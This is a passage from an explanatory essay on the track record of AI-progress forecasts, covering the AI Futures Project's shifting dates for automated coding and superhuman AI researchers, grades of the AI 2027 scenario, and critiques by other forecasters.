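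Outsiders can observe much of this more easily than software research. Orders for chip-making equipment and the start of factory construction come years before the chips do. The time from a finished chip design to large shipments would show whether AI was speeding up production as well as design. If that time stayed the same while AI designed better chips, factories would still limit how quickly those chips became available.

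## How well have forecasts built on these quantities done?

Most recent forecasts of AI progress predicted slower progress than occurred, and the forecasters who use these quantities most have moved their dates by years, both earlier and later. These track records cover predictions of when milestones arrive and how early progress speeds up. No forecast of the time from automated AI research to superhuman systems has been tested, because no company has fully automated AI research yet.

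The AI Futures Project has the fullest record, because it publishes its inputs and grades its own predictions.

### Nineteen months of changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The team chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, but their medians were later. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication. He suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team thought possible.

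The table shows how the medians of two members of the group moved. They are for an automated coder unless it says otherwise.

| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028, for an intelligence explosion | 2030, for a somewhat stronger coding milestone |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
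| November 2026 | Probably 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher |

The dates in the second row are later mainly because the group rebuilt its model, and in the new version AI speeds up research less before full automation. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better modelling moved the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years and changed the group's views more than new data did. The April 2026 dates are earlier again, mostly because of data. Kokotajlo and colleagues had seen a faster trend in time horizon and strong results from Claude Opus 4.6. They also moved their medians for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

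Lifland's adjustments show how hard it is to correct for unknown errors. In early 2025 the model's median for the stronger coding milestone was December 2028, but Lifland suspected mistakes in the model and chose 2030. By December 2025 that adjustment looked wise, so Lifland added time again, choosing mid-2032 when the new model gave late 2030. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the second adjustment will have made the forecast worse.

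In August, Lifland and colleagues also published ranges. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance for June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's range is so wide that almost no arrival date could refute it. But three months later, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, by the end of 2027. Lifland can't have thought that likely in August, when he gave even odds of an automated coder before 2030.

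In November the group also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### Progress at 65%, then 70–90%, of the scenario's pace

The group grades *AI 2027* by dividing actual progress on each measure by the progress the scenario described, so 100% means on schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, averaged over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, though they considered this a worse guide.

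The measures differed greatly:

- SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, lagged badly. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level that companies in the scenario reached in June.
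- Computing power grew roughly on schedule, except perhaps in the largest training run.
- AI's uplift to software research was behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025.

The grade for time horizon depended on the comparison curve. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical simulated history that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the original published curve, which contained an error.

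By August the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The largest error was in the forecast for public salience, a survey measure of how much people think about AI, which had not risen. The group wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure. Uplift was still far behind most of the other quantities. Among the scenario's qualitative predictions, the spread of coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but the predicted merger of China's AI projects into one national effort had not happened by the middle of the year.

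The grades convert easily into dates. The scenario put full coding automation 1.75 years after its publication in April 2025, so:

arrival = April 2025 + 1.75 years ÷ pace

A pace of 75% gives mid-2027, as the group calculated. The ends of its range, 90% and 70%, give March and October 2027. These dates assume that the pace stays constant and that a single average is meaningful. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A forecaster who used only revenue would have concluded that the scenario was too slow.

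### The acceleration that the August model did not expect

The group's largest known miss came within three months of the August update. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then derived a 1.7-fold speedup from a single METR report on Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in that report.

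They put 1.7 five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Yet in August they had judged AI's contribution to research to be far behind the scenario. Anthropic's researchers almost certainly did not gain that much in three months, so much of the change must come from re-estimating the same quantity.

Kokotajlo's August figures give a rough idea of the size of the miss. They put coding uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, which gives about 2.5 by November. If AI had given all research work that much uplift and experiment compute had stayed on trend, overall progress in Greenblatt's model would be about 1.4 times as fast. Reaching 1.7 would take an uplift of about 3.7. There is a gap, though not an enormous one, and some of it may be measurement error. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If the pace were 1.5 times the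 old one and AI caused 80% of the excess, AI's own contribution would be 1.4.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the model's parameter values and its structure. One of their leading candidates concerns coding as AI approaches the automated coder milestone, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusion. Research taste is another candidate, because the simulated histories that reached 1.7 usually had AI with better taste.

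In the August update, Brendan Halstead warned that the group was not using research taste to predict arrival dates, although in early results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. He added that the forecasting model's input data had not changed since December, and that the model did not account precisely for a rumoured backlog of pretraining gains that could push 2026 above trend.

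The December 2025 rebuild is also suspect, because the November figure contradicts the assumption that moved its dates later. The group may have overcorrected for an overestimate.

With the new figure, the group's methods give these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only histories that reach 1.7 by November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
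| Growth in uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Simple model by Tom Davidson, if a software explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The third row has two dates because the forecast depends on how much AI helped in the past. The date is December if staff have reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. July is earlier because, in that case, the same speed-up must have happened in less time.

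### How other forecasters have done

Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra judged her forecast much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once each. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

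METR's November update put recent models' time horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. She may have been too low in January and too high in March, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime and the year is not over.

Todd scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. In a late-2024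 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

Todd attributes the errors in his early forecasts partly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

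Forecasters underestimate AI progress less consistently than his title suggests. In a survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo, forecasters expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Ryan Greenblatt had also thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be much faster, with a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, so Greenblatt now thought it less likely that AI research would be automated soon. He concluded that most paths to full automation before 2028 would need a trend-breaking breakthrough.

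Anthropic's prediction of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027 will soon be checkable. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

The sharpest criticism of the fast forecasts uses data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks in *AI 2027* with the length of tasks that AI completes at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's tasks are more than 100 times as long. Extending METR's results to September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

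An 80% standard exaggerates this gap. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, that alone would cut the model's 80% horizon to a tenth of its length. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which a fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts based on METR's tasks will have been much more accurate for those tasks than for real work.

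### When methods agree

In August the group's three methods for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive (time horizon, revenue and coding uplift) gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the dates.

Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence if they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of three methods has a typical error of 24 months. Averaging their dates cuts the error to about 14 months if the errors are independent, but only to about 22 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

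The three August methods each estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the model then uses the same forecast of effective compute to turn each estimate into a date. If that forecast has effective compute growing too slowly, all three dates are too late.

The forecasters also chose many of the values themselves. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth. If an automated coder required ten times today's revenue, it would then be 14 to 17 months away instead of 12. They admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the results of the simplified uplift calculation before choosing his values for it.

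Forecasters also borrow from one another. Kokotajlo chose a five-month doubling time for uplift partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling in her analysis of METR's report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says he had been looking at Cotra's work when he made a revenue prediction for that earlier scenario. These exchanges probably improve each forecast, but they make agreement between the forecasts weaker evidence that they are right.

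Two older forecasts shared a large error about algorithmic progress. In 2020 Cotra estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain, and her median date was about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added AI's help with research and moved the date about a decade earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Both predicted spending and chip prices well. But both expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the true figure was 200%, according to a passage from that retrospective that a reader quoted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain. Cotra based her 30% figure mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task.

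The November methods have a similar weakness, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. They may also share an assumption about research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model to separate two kinds of taste. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large run, which researchers can check. The other is judging whether a better score will make an AI model more useful in practice, which is much harder to check. In the adapted model, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast. The slower rate is a guess, but using it delays the date by 20 months, more than the whole spread in the table of methods.

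### Do people overreact to alarming evidence?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, but later decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He finds their revisions suspiciously asymmetric because alarming evidence moves people more readily than reassuring evidence. Some people wrote that METR's report made them feel physically ill. Tadepalli counts Google DeepMind's return to the frontier and OpenAI's survey of its researchers as reassuring evidence.

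Zvi Mowshowitz had offered a different explanation a few days earlier in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He argues that many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. On this view, the reaction looks excessive only because people should have revised their forecasts months before. But he also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%.

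Published forecasts allow a partial check. People who weigh evidence properly should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Greenblatt moved to later dates in August 2025, and the AI Futures Project did the same that December, so neither ignores reassuring evidence. The AI Futures Project's next three revisions were all towards earlier dates. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that its revisions are predictable. The pattern fits slow acceptance of a real trend slightly better than a single overreaction. However, these forecasts come from a few people who publish their reasoning, and Tadepalli's complaint is about a much larger crowd.

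### The forecasts nobody can grade yet

In December 2025 Kokotajlo said that he did not trust the group's model very much on arrival dates, and trusted it even less on takeoff. Nothing since then has tested its takeoff forecasts. In February 2026 his median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Both estimates cover more than the time from automated AI research to superintelligence, because they also include the time it takes to automate research taste.

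The gradings don't directly test how fast a takeoff would be. Lifland and Kokotajlo got a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029 by running the scenario's one-year takeoff at 65% of its pace, which makes it last about a year and a half. But they measured that pace on benchmarks, revenue and other trends from before the takeoff, which may reveal little about its speed.

Some takeoff forecasts also depend directly on judgement. In August, Halstead worried that the model left out AI's help with making chips, so in each simulation he capped the time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. As a result, that step can't take longer than two years in a quarter of his simulations, whatever the evidence on returns to research effort.

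Since August the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong. Even without a slowdown, if coding automation arrives on Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027, his one-year takeoff forecast can't be checked until late 2028. On Lifland's dates, the check would come in early 2032.
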